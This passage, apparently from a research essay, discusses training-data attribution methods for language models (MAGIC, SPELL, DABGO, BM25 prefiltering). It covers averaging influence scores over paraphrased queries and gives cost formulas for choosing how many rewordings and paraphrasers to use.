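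Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied MAGIC to whole sets of queries. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 118 passages that animal-welfare advocates had added to Wikipedia and 118 other Wikipedia passages. They then attributed the model's loss on 80 questions about animal welfare and, separately, on 90 general questions about the same organisations and people. This took ten runs, one per set for each of five random seeds. Scoring every question separately would have taken 850. In all five seeds, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions came from the advocates. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten did, about as many as expected by chance. Each set mixed questions with different content, so the experiment shows that scoring a whole set at once saves runs, but it does not test averaging over paraphrases.

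Chen and colleagues offer a compromise for investigators who want separate scores. One backward run can measure any weighted sum of queries, so they measure a limited number of sums and estimate the individual scores from those. Their SPELL algorithm chooses sums that help predict the effects of retraining. For 500 test passages, its predictions from 100 backward runs had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.995 for 500 separate runs. Rewordings of one text probably have more similar gradients than 500 different passages do, so fewer runs might be enough, but this is untested.

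Averaging does not help when the backward run fails. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), MAGIC's calculation overflowed when run over the full training of an 86-million-parameter model. Limiting the size of the gradients stopped the overflow, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. Running the calculation over windows of 100 training steps gave correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 on a 152-million-parameter model, but each window covers only the documents used in those steps.

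### Averages in DABGO

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* presents DABGO, a method that trains on the output instead. It makes two copies of the model, then trains one for ten steps to make the generated text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A training document's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

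The average over rewordings belongs in the loss that those 20 steps change. With 20 rewordings of 200 tokens each, the steps process 80,000 tokens instead of the 4,000 for a single wording, but the scan still computes two losses per training document. Running the method separately on each rewording would require 40 copies of the model and 40 losses per document.

The two procedures can also give different rankings, because DABGO's score is not linear. Suppose a document's loss differs between the copies by 0.1 for one rewording and −0.1 for another. Averaging the loss over the rewordings before scoring would roughly cancel these differences, while averaging the two absolute scores would give 0.1. The first result is closer to the paraphrase-averaged target, which also lets a positive effect on one wording offset a negative effect on another.

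### Preselecting documents by word overlap

One way to avoid the full scan is to compute gradients only for documents that share words with the completion. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a search formula similar to BM25 to pick 10,000 candidates, a thousandth of the 10 million sequences in their larger scans. For most queries, they estimated that an unfiltered scan would have to cover about 5 million sequences to find as many highly influential ones.

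But the filter brings back the bias that averaging is meant to remove. If a document expresses the same idea as the completion in different words, it may never reach the shortlist, and then averaging cannot raise its rank. Grosse and colleagues warn that filtering hides some of the most interesting cases of abstract generalisation. For the shutdown dialogue, their unfiltered search ranked the scene with the spaceship computer Hal first. The top result from the filtered search was a passage in which a chronically ill person imagines their body parts arguing.

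The risk depends on the completion. It is small when a unique name identifies the source, as with the invented functions of Yu and colleagues, because every faithful rewording would keep the name. Style is harder to find this way. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* measured how much one training step on a method's top 20 passages changed the probability of a generated text. For texts about Wikipedia subjects, the change was 68 per cent with BM25 and 77 per cent with DABGO. For continuations of literary works, it was 104 per cent with BM25 and 471 per cent with DABGO.

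Searching with every rewording and combining the results gives a better shortlist. Twenty lists of 10,000 contain at most 200,000 different documents, or 102 million tokens, which is 2 per cent of the full scan. Taking only the top 500 from each list would keep the total to at most 10,000. Some lists will include documents that match only a stock phrase, but these are still ranked by their averaged influence score.

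The union can still miss documents that share no distinctive words with any rewording. Adding 100,000 random documents gives a rough check. If several score as high as the shortlist's best documents, the filter is missing too much and the investigator should scan more of the data.

### Choosing the number of rewordings

Another rewording is worth adding if it reduces the noise in the scores by enough to justify its price. According to the variance formula, going from K to K + 1 rewordings lowers the variance of the mean by:

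s² / [K(K + 1)], where s² = σ²(1 − ρ)

Here s² is the variance of a document's scores across rewordings, averaged over documents. A pilot with five rewordings and a few thousand documents can estimate it. The pilot should include documents likely to rank near the top, because most documents have scores close to zero.

The investigator then chooses b, the smallest reduction in variance that would justify the work of one more rewording, and stops when s²/[K(K + 1)] falls below b, which happens near K = s/√b. If each rewording must remove at least 1 per cent of s², the rule gives 10 rewordings; if 0.1 per cent is enough, it gives 32. Cutting the work per rewording to a tenth therefore justifies about three times as many. This work is mostly the time people spend writing or checking the text, since computing a gradient adds so little.

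More rewordings cannot reduce errors in the attribution method. In the tests by Quirke and colleagues on a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, the average rank correlation with retraining was 0.98 for MAGIC but only 0.26 for EK-FAC. Nor can they lower the floor of ρσ² that comes from the paraphraser's habits, which takes another paraphraser. If adding a paraphraser costs A, each rewording costs B, and the paraphrasers have unrelated habits, the variance is lowest for a given budget when each one supplies this many rewordings:

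m = √[(A/B) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If ρ = 0.2 and adding a paraphraser takes as many resources as ten rewordings, m is about six, so twenty-four rewordings would come from four paraphrasers. Language models tend to write in similar ways, so each additional model will help less than the formula assumes.
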